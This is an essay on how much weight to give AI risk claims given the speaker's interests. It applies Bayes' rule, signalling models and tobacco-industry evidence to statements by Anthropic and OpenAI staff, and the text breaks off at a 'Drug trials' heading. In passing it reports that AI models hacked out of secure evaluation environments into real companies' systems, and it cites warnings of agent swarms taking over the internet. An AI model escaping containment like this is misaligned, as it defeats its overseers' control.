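# How much weight AI risk claims deserve, given who employs the speaker

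## Who makes claims about AI risk, and what do they stand to gain or lose?

Chief executives, engineers, professors, campaigners and journalists all make public claims about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some warn that AI could kill everyone, while others call it safe or call the warnings hype. The best informed of them work for frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly by selling access to their models, while Google and Meta earn theirs mostly from advertising but are spending heavily on AI. All four pay many of their staff partly in shares.

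Listeners cannot easily do without AI company staff. *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column on politics and business, points out that the large AI companies work with new models weeks before release and see early training data on later models months in advance, so their staff often warn about progress that neither the public nor the government can observe. The column also reports that when a company predicts catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up the technology, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing".

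A conflict of interest is a stake, financial or otherwise, that could bias what a person concludes or says. Having one is not a fault. An engineer with ten million dollars in company shares has a conflict of interest even if everything the engineer says is honest and correct. A professor who has argued one thesis for twenty years also has something to lose.

### Four kinds of claim

People make statements about AI risk that differ a good deal as evidence. Examples of most kinds appeared within a few days in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and two colleagues who stayed agreed with parts of it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

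Some claims are about things people saw inside a company. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that models from several developers had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments" and into the systems of real companies. Other people with access to the records can confirm or deny this. Being an insider is mostly an advantage for claims like this, though the insider's interests can still affect which events they mention.

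Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that could take over the entire internet, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The deadline makes this forecast partly testable. But the forecast is about what AI could do, and a capability that nobody uses may leave no public trace, so people could still disagree in September 2027 about whether it came true.

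An extinction estimate is the probability a person gives to AI killing all humans or causing a similarly bad outcome. Evan Hubinger, who heads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), put it above 10% within the next decade. Amodei's figure is between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Estimates like these are not limited to people employed by AI companies. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave 5%, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Such estimates are hard to check, because ten years without a catastrophe would not refute an estimate of 10%, and nobody would survive an extinction to confirm it. Seeing new models early helps insiders judge how capable AI systems are becoming,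 but it helps them much less in predicting how governments, rivals and the public will respond. Insiders therefore have a smaller knowledge advantage when estimating extinction risk than when reporting an event, and their interests can influence their estimates more.

Finally, a speaker may judge a company's conduct. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." This judgement rests partly on what Coxon said about the staff, that OpenAI's had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it and raced anyway. It also rests on a standard of responsible conduct. A listener can accept everything Coxon saw and still reject the judgement, for instance because they think a less careful rival would replace any company that stopped.

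One resignation letter or interview may contain all four. A good reason to believe its account of an event is not necessarily a reason to believe its estimate of extinction risk.

### Five kinds of speaker

Company leaders are the founders and senior executives of frontier AI companies. Current staff are those companies' other employees, and former staff are people who have left one of them. Academics hold university posts. Outside critics comment on AI risk from campaigns, think tanks, journalism or independent research. The table lists what each group typically knows and the incentives it typically faces, though individuals will know more or less, or have stronger or weaker incentives, than is typical of their group.

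| Speaker | Knows at first hand | Can gain from alarm | Can gain from reassurance | What speaking can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Unreleased models, internal tests, budgets and plans | Attention to the power of the product; a name for candour; rules that burden rivals more | Sales, a higher share price, easier fundraising, lighter regulation | Customers, government contracts, investors' lawsuits |
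| Current staff | Their own team's models and tests; colleagues' private opinions | Support for their own safety work; standing among like-minded peers | The value of their shares; good relations with managers | Promotion, access to projects, the job itself |
| Former staff | What they saw up to the day they left | An audience; a new career in policy, research or campaigning | The value of shares they kept; future work in the industry | Friendships, references and, under some exit agreements, legal or financial penalties |
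| Academics | Published research and released models; sometimes privileged access | Grants, citations, press attention | Company funding, computing power, consultancy | Joint projects with companies; standing among colleagues who disagree |
| Outside critics | Public documents, released models, what their sources tell them | Readers, donations, influence on legislation | Access to executives; a reputation for level-headedness | Credibility when a prediction fails; the goodwill of funders or readers |

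Every row contains a motive for alarm and a motive for reassurance, so a speaker's employer does not by itself show which way their claims might be distorted. The employer does affect how much the speaker has at stake and how good their information is, and the two tend to increase together. Company leaders have the widest view and the most to lose, while outside critics usually lack both their access to information and their shares in the company.

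The losses in the last column can be large, even for a company. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced an order to federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide. Its losses came from a position on how its products are used, and a company might not accept losses as large to publish an embarrassing test result.

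### The size of the financial stake

In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, and the next day Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the offering at $83 a share. Buyers paid about $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares. Google now owns part of a direct competitor to its own AI laboratory, and several of the others sell the chips that AI companies use to run their models. An interest in how the public sees AI therefore extends well beyond the companies that train it.

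Anthropic's offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and the first day's trading raised that to nearly $1.8 trillion (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires*, 2026). Some observers doubt that the price will hold. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford, told Cameron (*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, 2026) that the company had only just begun to make an operating profit, on thin margins, and had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power.

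Staff own a large part of Anthropic. Employees held about 1.8 billion stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price (on average $2.91), and over 1.1 billion shares or similar rights. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the total at $232 billion at the offer price, or roughly $44 million for each of about 5,300 employees. That average is somewhat misleading because former staff may hold part of the total and early recruits hold far more than late ones. One estimate that Cameron cites has up to 2,800 employees above $10 million and 600 above $100 million, which would put the median employee only a little over $10 million. Another estimate, in Fore's article, has at least 400 above $100 million.

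Because the options cost so little to exercise, this wealth moves almost one for one with the share price. Each $1 rise in the price adds about $2.9 billion to the holders' combined wealth, or an average of about $550,000 per current employee. The price closed at $97.17 on the first day, up more than $14.

Employees have less direct financial motive to keep quiet than the size of their shareholdings suggests. If a researcher's public warning lowered the share price by 0.1 percent, which would be a remarkable effect for one post, a researcher with $10 million in shares would lose $10,000. A founder with $20 billion would lose $20 million, and a founder's own words are much more likely to move the price. An ordinary employee has more to fear from a manager's displeasure than from a fall in the share price. Owning shares may gradually influence what employees believe, since strict regulation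 or a halt to development could destroy most of the shares' value, and people seldom welcome arguments for policies that would wipe out their savings.

What employees stand to gain also depends on when they can sell their shares. Vested equity means shares or similar rights that an employee has already earned, normally by staying for an agreed period. A person who leaves early usually forfeits the rest. Employees may not be free to sell even their vested shares. Anthropic's employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 earnings. The value of most of their holdings therefore still depends on what happens to the company in 2027 and beyond.

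According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 240 million shares each. At the offer price, each stake is worth roughly $19.9 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of this, which would leave each with about $4 billion. They still have a reason to want a high share price, since more money would then reach the causes they favour. Their control depends much less on these shares. Under the arrangements set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders own holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects the majority of the board.

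OpenAI's leaders are making public statements about AI while asking investors for money and preparing to raise more on the stock market. The company, which is still private, valued itself at $852 billion in March 2026 and filed for a share offering in June (ABC News, *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO*, 2026). In September it sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but interest fell short. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, relays a Financial Times report that some investors had reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI stocks. OpenAI lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, and by early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion on those terms (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). As of 1 December it expected to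 list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

OpenAI's staff have been able to sell shares before the listing. In 2026 the company arranged for current and former employees to sell about $7 billion of stock at the $852 billion valuation, and two earlier sales bring the total to more than $15 billion, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) puts the combined amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out by June at $14 billion. People who have already sold shares have less to gain or lose financially from what they say next. Former employees could also sell, which shows that people can keep a financial interest in a company after they leave.

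### Who gets heard

Interests affect who speaks as well as what the speakers say. This creates a selection effect, in which the people heard from are not typical of the group. People who think the whole enterprise reckless may never apply to an AI company, and those who change their minds after joining may leave, while contented colleagues stay and have no reason to write anything in public. Selection can also favour alarm. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, which probably attracts recruits who already feared AI. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. That is too many people to be a handful of eccentrics, but the letter is weak evidence of what their colleagues think, since those who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never read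 it.

### Two opposite suspicions

Listeners distrust insiders for two opposing reasons. Some think insiders exaggerate the danger, because a technology that could end the world also sounds worth buying, and because fear brings attention and influence. Others think insiders hide the danger, because frightened customers, regulators and investors cost a company money. The first group will give an insider's warning less weight, while the second will give it more because they see it as a partial admission.

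Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers of its shares, has 93 of its 335 pages on risk factors, by Ortutay's count, against 38 of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX. The risk factors include the statement that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The founders' letter to investors describes building AI as harnessing "cognition itself", so the same document contains both the danger and the sales pitch. Yet Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside critic who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded after a close reading that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that existential risk gets only a brief mention and that alignment problems appear mostly as ordinary business troubles.

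The page count is weak evidence for exaggeration, because US rules oblige a company to disclose risks when it sells shares, and its lawyers have a strong incentive to list too many. Mowshowitz's comparison of what the company tells investors with what its own people say elsewhere is a better test. A statement that AI could pose existential risks is much milder than a chief executive's estimate of 10% to 25%. That gap fits the suspicion that the company hides its concerns, at least from people buying shares, but it doesn't show whether the 10% to 25% estimate was itself too high.

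## How far should a claim from an interested speaker change your mind?

A listener who thinks insiders exaggerate and one who thinks they hide things disagree about what makes an insider speak. Each can put that view into numbers by estimating how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if the claim were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then determines how far the statement should change the listener's mind.

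### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that the speaker would make it if the claim is false. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by 10, and a ratio of 1/2 halves them. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 to 1 give a probability of 3/4, or 75%.

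If a speaker is equally likely to make a claim whether or not it is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim should not change your mind. In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) calls such a signal neutral and shows that it leaves every listener's belief unchanged, whatever they believed before. An optimist and a pessimist about AI can therefore agree that a statement is worthless as evidence, even if they disagree about how risky AI is.

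The formula does not include the speaker's honesty. A company spokesperson may sincerely believe that a product is safe because the company hires people who think so and shows them the encouraging test results. If the spokesperson would say "it is safe" whether or not it was, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, as it would coming from a practised liar.

### A worked example

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's new AI model has a serious safety problem, and then hears one of four statements. The probabilities in the table are invented. Nobody has measured them for real speakers, so a listener has to estimate them.

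| Statement | Probability of hearing it if there is a problem | Probability of hearing it if there is none | Likelihood ratio | New probability of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company says the model is safe | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 8.6% |
| A campaigner warns of a problem | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 11% |
| An employee warns in public, at a cost to their career | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 53% |
| The same campaigner says the model is safe | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 3.6% |

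For the employee, multiplying the old odds of 1 to 9 by 10 gives new odds of 10 to 9, which is a probability of 10/19, or about 53%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

The company's reassurance barely changes the listener's estimate, because the company would probably say the same thing if there were a problem. The campaigner's warning barely changes it either, because the campaigner, despite owning no shares in anything, would probably give the same warning if there were no problem. But the campaigner's reassurance lowers the estimate from 10% to 3.6%, much further than the company's does, even though the two statements may be word for word the same. A speaker's interest matters to the extent that it makes what they say depend less on what is true.

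Before the campaigner speaks, the listener can expect a warning with probability 86% and a reassurance with probability 14%. A warning would raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 11% and a reassurance would lower it to 3.6%, so the average of the campaigner's two rows, weighted by these probabilities, is exactly the original 10%. The same holds for every speaker, so a rational listener should move only slightly when someone who was almost certain to give a warning does so, and would learn more on the rare occasions when that person doesn't. For the company, the listener would learn more if it declined to call its model safe. By the invented figures, this happens with probability 0.20 if there is a problem and 0.05 if there is none, so the ratio would be 4 and the listener should go from 10% to about 31%.

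The listener's 53% after the employee's warning depends heavily on the 0.02 chance of a false alarm, meaning a warning about a sound model. If the employee has a grudge, a book contract or a settled conviction that all AI is dangerous, the listener might raise that chance to 0.10, which cuts the ratio from 10 to 2 and the result to 18%. If the employee's conviction is strong enough to make the chance 0.15, the result is 13%. The result also depends on the listener's starting point. With the original ratio of 10, a listener who began at 1% should end at 9% and one who began at 50% should end at 91%, so two people can give the same warning the same weight and still disagree about whether there is a problem.

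Personal risk makes a statement more credible only if it deters people with weak grounds more than people with strong ones. That seems a fair guess for most employees who depend on their salary, but a poor one for a zealot. A risk that deterred everyone equally would leave the ratio unchanged. If the threat of dismissal halved both of the employee's probabilities, to 0.10 and 0.01, the ratio would still be 10. A risk that silences many people who do know of a problem also makes their silence less reassuring, a difficulty that exit agreements made worse for former staff.

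The table's figures also apply only to a particular employee the listener had in mind beforehand. Suppose the company has 100 employees like this one. Even if there is no problem, the chance that at least one of them warns is 87%. A headline that "an employee" has raised the alarm then has a ratio of only about 1.15, and raises the listener's probability of a problem from 10% to a little over 11%. The number of employees who speak is far more informative, since the listener should expect about two warnings if there is no problem and about twenty if there is one.

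### When several speakers agree

Now suppose the listener knows two employees by name and both warn. If the second employee's decision to speak depends on whether there is a problem, but not otherwise on what the first did, the listener can multiply the odds by 10 again. Odds of 10 to 9 become 100 to 9, or about 92%. If the second employee merely repeats the first's warning, the listener should stay at 53%.

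The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves this in a study of how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once the listener knows the guru's opinion, the followers' opinions add nothing, however many followers there are. The proof turns on the follower's own likelihood ratio, calculated on the assumption that the listener has already heard the leader:

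probability that the follower agrees, given that the leader believes the claim and it is true ÷ probability that the follower agrees, given that the leader believes the claim and it is false

A blind follower agrees whether the leader is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is 1. Goldman points out that someone who agrees with the leader only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds no evidence if that rate is the same for the leader's true and false beliefs. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

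Real colleagues usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose the second employee reads the first one's evidence, looks for holes in it, and would endorse the warning with probability 0.6 if it is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the listener's confidence in the warning should rise from 53% to 69%. Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can earn this extra weight. The second person may have reached the belief independently, as with two eyewitnesses, or may have heard the first person's reasons and tested them against objections the first person never considered.

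Ten news stories about one resignation letter are therefore one piece of evidence. The two Anthropic employees who stayed at the company agreed with parts of Jacob Coxon's warning. Their agreement counts for more than repetition, since people who accept some of a colleague's claims and leave out others have evidently thought about them. But it counts for less than agreement from two strangers would. Goldman remarks that people who work in the same field very commonly share influences, even if neither has persuaded the other, and researchers at one company hear the same talks and read the same internal documents.

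Other philosophers have refined or disputed Goldman's result. Barnett argues that if a listener could have been certain beforehand that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief deserves only as much weight as the belief of one of them alone. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can be informative in at least one way. If an engineer usually sides with whichever colleague has the best judgement, a listener who doesn't already know how good a colleague's judgement is can learn something about it from whether the engineer sides with that colleague.

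A small group's agreement may be stronger evidence than a large group's. Five people who reach a view separately, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 32, while fifty people who repeat one expert with a ratio of 10 still have a ratio of 10.

A shared interest is a shared source of error. Goldman considers a bias that runs through a whole field more troublesome than one person's financial stake, partly because outsiders find it harder to see. If a hundred employees who all hold shares in a company call its product safe, their mistakes will tend to be in the same direction, so the hundredth opinion adds little to the first few. Agreement between people with opposing interests is stronger evidence. In the example, if the company and the campaigner both call the model safe, and each judges independently, the listener's probability that it is unsafe should drop to about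 3%, and almost all of that drop comes from the campaigner's judgment.

### How much can an interested speaker credibly say?

So far we have assumed that speakers have fixed habits. A speaker who knows that listeners will discount their words may change what they say, and listeners may adjust in turn.

A known, steady bias would be easy to correct. The psychologists Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) distinguish a source's expertise (how closely its reports track the truth) from its bias (how far its reports are above or below the truth on average). A thermometer that always reads three degrees high is as useful as an accurate one to anyone who knows about the error. If a lobbyist always reported double the true cost of a regulation, a minister could halve the figure. But lobbyists can guess that the minister is halving their figures and adjust them, so their bias may not stay steady.

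*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, and who sends the receiver a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Lying carries no penalty, and each side understands the other's motives. In this model, the sender will not report the exact truth, but can credibly report which of several ranges contains the truth.

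For example, suppose an AI model's danger is somewhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The company knows the danger and wants the rules 10 points looser. If the regulator took exact figures at face value, a company whose model had a danger of 70 would report 60. Once the regulator learned to add 10, the company would learn to subtract 20, and exact figures would soon be useless to the regulator.

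The company can still credibly make one coarse distinction. Suppose it can say only "below 70" or "above 70", and the regulator responds with the middle of the range, a strictness of 35 or 85. A company whose danger is 50 would like a strictness of 40, which is much closer to 35 than to 85, so it says "below 70". A company whose danger is 80 would like 70. The honest message gets it a strictness 15 points too high, and the false one would get it a strictness 35 points too low, so it says "above 70". At exactly 70 the company wants 60, which is 25 points from either response. No company gains by lying, so the regulator can believe the message.

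If the company wanted rules only 5 points looser, it could credibly distinguish three ranges, with divisions at about 53 and 87. If it wanted them 25 or more points looser, it could convey nothing at all. This matches Crawford and Sobel's general finding that communication can be more informative the more alike the two sides' preferences are. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such range-reporting equilibria exist, and supplied a correct proof of the same theorem.)

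In the example, the company's reassurance covers everything from 0 to 70 while its alarm covers only 70 to 100, so the alarm is more precise as well as more surprising. The size of the conflict of interest also depends on the question. Leaders of AI companies would die in an extinction like everybody else, so they share the public's interest in preventing one. They may still differ from the public over how much risk is worth running for a given profit, or over whether it would be worse for a rival to have the same technology, and their claims deserve less weight on those questions.

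Crawford and Sobel assume that a sender can say anything. Milgrom instead studies a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misstate it, perhaps because buyers can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. Buyers respond with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, so his best reply is to disclose everything.

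Suppose five companies have safety scores of 1 to 5, each company knows its own score, and buyers start by assuming that a silent company is average. The company with a 5 will publish, since 5 is better than average. Buyers then know that the silent companies score at most 4, with an average of 2.5, so the companies with a 4 and a 3 gain by publishing too. That leaves silent companies with an average of 1.5, so the company with a 2 publishes. Only the company with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers can infer its score from its silence. If a seller could have shown good news and didn't, the good news probably doesn't exist.

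This argument holds only if buyers know that the seller has data to withhold. Milgrom says that, in effect, the buyer can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders can rarely check such a statement from an AI company, because they do not know which tests it ran. A second version of Milgrom's model is closer to their position. In it, buyers can take in only a limited number of results, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Sensible buyers then assume that every unreported result is no better than the worst reported one. If a company runs forty safety tests and publishes ten good results, a reader who knows about the forty should treat the lowest published score as a ceiling on the other thirty. Readers who do not know about the other thirty will be too impressed by the ten.

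According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most economic theory on the subject assumes either that speakers can hide things but not lie, or that they can lie freely. Public statements about AI range between the two. A company that puts a false statement in a prospectus risks lawsuits, so the main worry is omission, and Milgrom's sceptical buyer is a good model for the reader. A chief executive who tells a conference that AI will transform medicine within five years risks very little, so Crawford and Sobel's coarse ranges are about the most the audience can hope for.

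Philosopher Alexander Guerrero (2016) asks whether a layperson's position is hopeless if every available expert may be biased or may have different goals from the layperson. Someone reading about AI is usually in roughly this position. In these models it is not hopeless, because partly opposed interests make communication less precise, and only a large enough conflict makes it worthless.

### Statements against interest

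American courts generally refuse hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception when the speaker cannot testify and the statement was so damaging to their money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In likelihood terms, the exception covers statements that people seldom make without believing them.

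The rule has two limits that also apply outside courtrooms. It guarantees at most that the speaker believed the statement, and a sincere person can be wrong. It also covers only those remarks in a confession that themselves incriminate the speaker, as the Supreme Court held in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found cocaine in a man's rented car, and he told an investigator that he was carrying it for somebody else. Admitting to the cocaine hurt him, but naming another man as its owner might have helped him. An AI company's announcement can likewise combine an admission that its model broke out of a test environment, which hurts the company, with a claim that its competitors take less care, which doesn't. The admission should not make the claim about competitors more credible.

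Psychologists have tested whether ordinary listeners reason this way. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, participants read a statement, attributed to either a criminal or a prosecutor, arguing for either stronger or weaker powers for prosecutors. The criminal had little effect when he argued for weaker powers. When he argued for stronger powers, he was very persuasive, according to a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly, and did at least as well as the prosecutor making the same case.

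Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) asked why this happens and separated two reasons for doubting a speaker. In their study, as Wood (1978) describes it in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly, at some financial risk, or slowly, at the risk of ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech for the quick, pro-environment solution. Some participants learned that the lawyer had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. In another version, participants instead learned that the audience was made up either of company workers or of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

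The lawyer's background led participants to expect that he might have a one-sided picture of the facts (a knowledge bias). His audience led them to expect that he might be saying what his listeners wanted to hear (a reporting bias). He persuaded participants less when his speech fitted either expected bias than when he spoke against his background or the wishes of the crowd. They thought him insincere only when the speech fitted an expected reporting bias.

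The distinction is useful because different checks expose the two biases. Reporting bias varies with the audience, so a listener can look for it by comparing what a person says to investors, to colleagues and under oath. Zvi Mowshowitz did this when he compared Anthropic's prospectus with its staff's other statements. Such comparisons cannot reveal a knowledge bias, because a person who has honestly absorbed a one-sided picture will repeat it to everyone. Making a sacrifice to speak out does not rule out a knowledge bias either, since an employee who resigns over a danger shows only that they believe in it.

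Wood lists nine earlier studies, including Walster's, in which speakers who departed from what their background or situation would predict generally came across as more honest, expert or impartial, and were more persuasive. Wood's own follow-up had less clear results. In it, 288 female psychology students read a message about restricting pornography on campus that went against their own opinion, from an interviewee whose known views on free speech either fitted the message or did not. Readers judged the unexpected speaker to be less biased and more influenced by factual evidence. The effect on their opinions was only marginally significant, and its direction is unclear because the thesis's results section reports more persuasion by the expected speaker while its discussion section reports the reverse. The follow-up therefore supports the claim that people notice bias, but gives little evidence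 on whether noticing it changes their minds.

Wood also found that readers of the unexpected speaker remembered fewer of the arguments, apparently because they took the speaker's seeming impartiality as reason enough to agree. An earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken found the opposite for topics that mattered more to the participants. If Wood's explanation is right, defectors from an AI company may persuade people more than their arguments should, at least when listeners have little stake in the question.

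People also forget, over time, to discount claims from sources they distrust. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports an experiment in which readers received the same material from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. Readers discounted the untrustworthy sources at first, but later they tended to stop connecting the material with its source and came to accept it. A reader who correctly ignores a claim as marketing in March may therefore believe it by June.

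All of these experiments measured how listeners responded to speakers or attributions that the experimenters had invented, mostly on questions where the experimenters had no true answer to compare with the listeners' opinions. The results show that people adjust for a speaker's interest in roughly the direction that Bayes' rule recommends, but they cannot show whether the adjustment is the right size.

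### Are motives relevant to truth?

"Dario Amodei profits when people think AI is powerful, so AI is not dangerous" is an ad hominem argument, a fallacy that attacks the speaker instead of the claim. A motive to warn makes a warning more probable even if there is no danger, which brings the likelihood ratio down towards 1 but not below it. A listener who distrusts a warning completely should therefore keep the view they held before hearing it, and not become more confident that AI is safe. The exception would be a speaker who is more likely to say something when it is false, such as a firm that issues reassurances only when it has something to cover up.

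A stronger version of the objection is that motives should not count at all, because an argument's merit does not depend on who makes it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction, defends something close to this in a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He reasons in Bayesian terms that the truth shapes the evidence and the evidence shapes the expert's opinion. A listener who has seen all the expert's evidence and can follow the reasoning therefore learns nothing more from the opinion. In Goldman's terms, the expert has become a non-discriminating reflector of the evidence, as a follower is of a guru. If the expert's reputation no longer matters at that point, neither do the expert's shares, salary or grudges.

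The argument is sound when its conditions hold. A computer-checked proof is correct no matter who paid for it. If a company publishes a safety test with its code and data, and a university group reruns it and gets the same result, the company's interests no longer bear on whether the result is right. Rejecting the result because of who published it would be a pure case of the fallacy.

The conditions often fail. When Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that AI models had hacked their way out of test environments, readers had no records to inspect. There was no argument to assess, only a report, and the sole question was how probable the report would be if nothing of the kind had happened. The interests of the person reporting are then part of the evidence, and so is the chance that colleagues would contradict a false account. (Here that chance is high, which is a good reason to believe Marks.)

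Listeners can only partly check the arguments behind many claims. Goldman distinguishes two ways they can gain from such an argument. In direct justification, the listener comes to accept the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, the listener cannot judge the premises but infers who probably knows more from how the speakers perform, for instance whether one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman warns that fluency is a poor guide, because debaters and coached witnesses can acquire it without knowing more about the subject. For technical questions, indirect justification is often all a layperson can get. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, which criticizes the approach of Goldman and his successors, accepts that trying to settle such questions for oneself is extremely unpromising, since the layperson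 lacks the experts' training.

Interests matter even for arguments that a listener can follow completely, because a speaker chooses which arguments to present. Yudkowsky concedes a related point in his essay: a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence someone considered will not reveal what they missed. Milgrom's salesman leaves things out deliberately. Everything he says is true and any buyer can check it, but a buyer who forgets that the salesman picked the most favorable facts will still pay too much. Similarly, an AI company's honest essay on the benefits of its products may survive every check and still leave readers too optimistic. Finding someone with the opposite interest and seeing what they add works better than guessing at the first speaker's sincerity.

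A single document may contain both arguments and testimony, which need different treatment. Coxon's complaint that AI companies race one another despite the danger is an argument. Anyone can weigh it by asking whether competition pushes companies to cut corners and whether one company could bear the consequences of stopping. Coxon's past employers and possible resentments have no bearing on it. Coxon's report that colleagues at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake is testimony, and it rests on Coxon's word and judgment of what other people understood. A reader should therefore ask how likely someone leaving in protest would be to say this about colleagues who had understood.

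Readers can check only part of an extinction estimate. Most of the reasons behind these estimates are public, and a careful reader can assess them without considering who made them. But two people who accept the same reasons can still arrive at 1% and 25%, because getting from reasons to a number takes judgement that outsiders can't retrace. The more a listener defers to someone else's number, the more they rely on that person's judgement, and the more relevant anything that might bias it becomes.

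## What happened when other industries paid the experts on their own risks?

Nobody has measured how often an AI company would call a dangerous model safe. Researchers have come closer in some older industries, where the danger later became clear or independent teams tested the same product. They could compare the claims of people with a stake to the truth, or at least to the claims of people without one.

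### Tobacco

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998), of the University of California, checked 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995, for authors' ties to the tobacco industry. Review articles summarise other people's research, so all of these authors could draw on much the same studies. Of the 31 reviews by authors with industry ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 (13%) of the other 75. After allowing for each article's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed, they found that industry ties were the only factor that predicted its conclusion.

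Review authors with tobacco industry ties were about seven times as likely as other authors to find no harm. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that they were 88 times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 16 to 476.

Passive smoking is harmful, so the 94% is a direct estimate of how often authors with ties would call a harmful thing harmless. Even if they always called harmless smoke harmless, the likelihood ratio of their reassurance would be at most 1/0.94, or about 1.06. That would raise a listener's confidence that smoke is harmless from 50% to less than 52%. For authors without ties, the maximum is 7.5, enough to raise the same listener's confidence to 88%.

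The study cannot show whether money changed the authors' minds or the industry sought out people who already doubted the harm. Readers can decide how far to trust a review without knowing which happened, though a regulator would need to know before deciding whether to ban such funding.

### Drug trials

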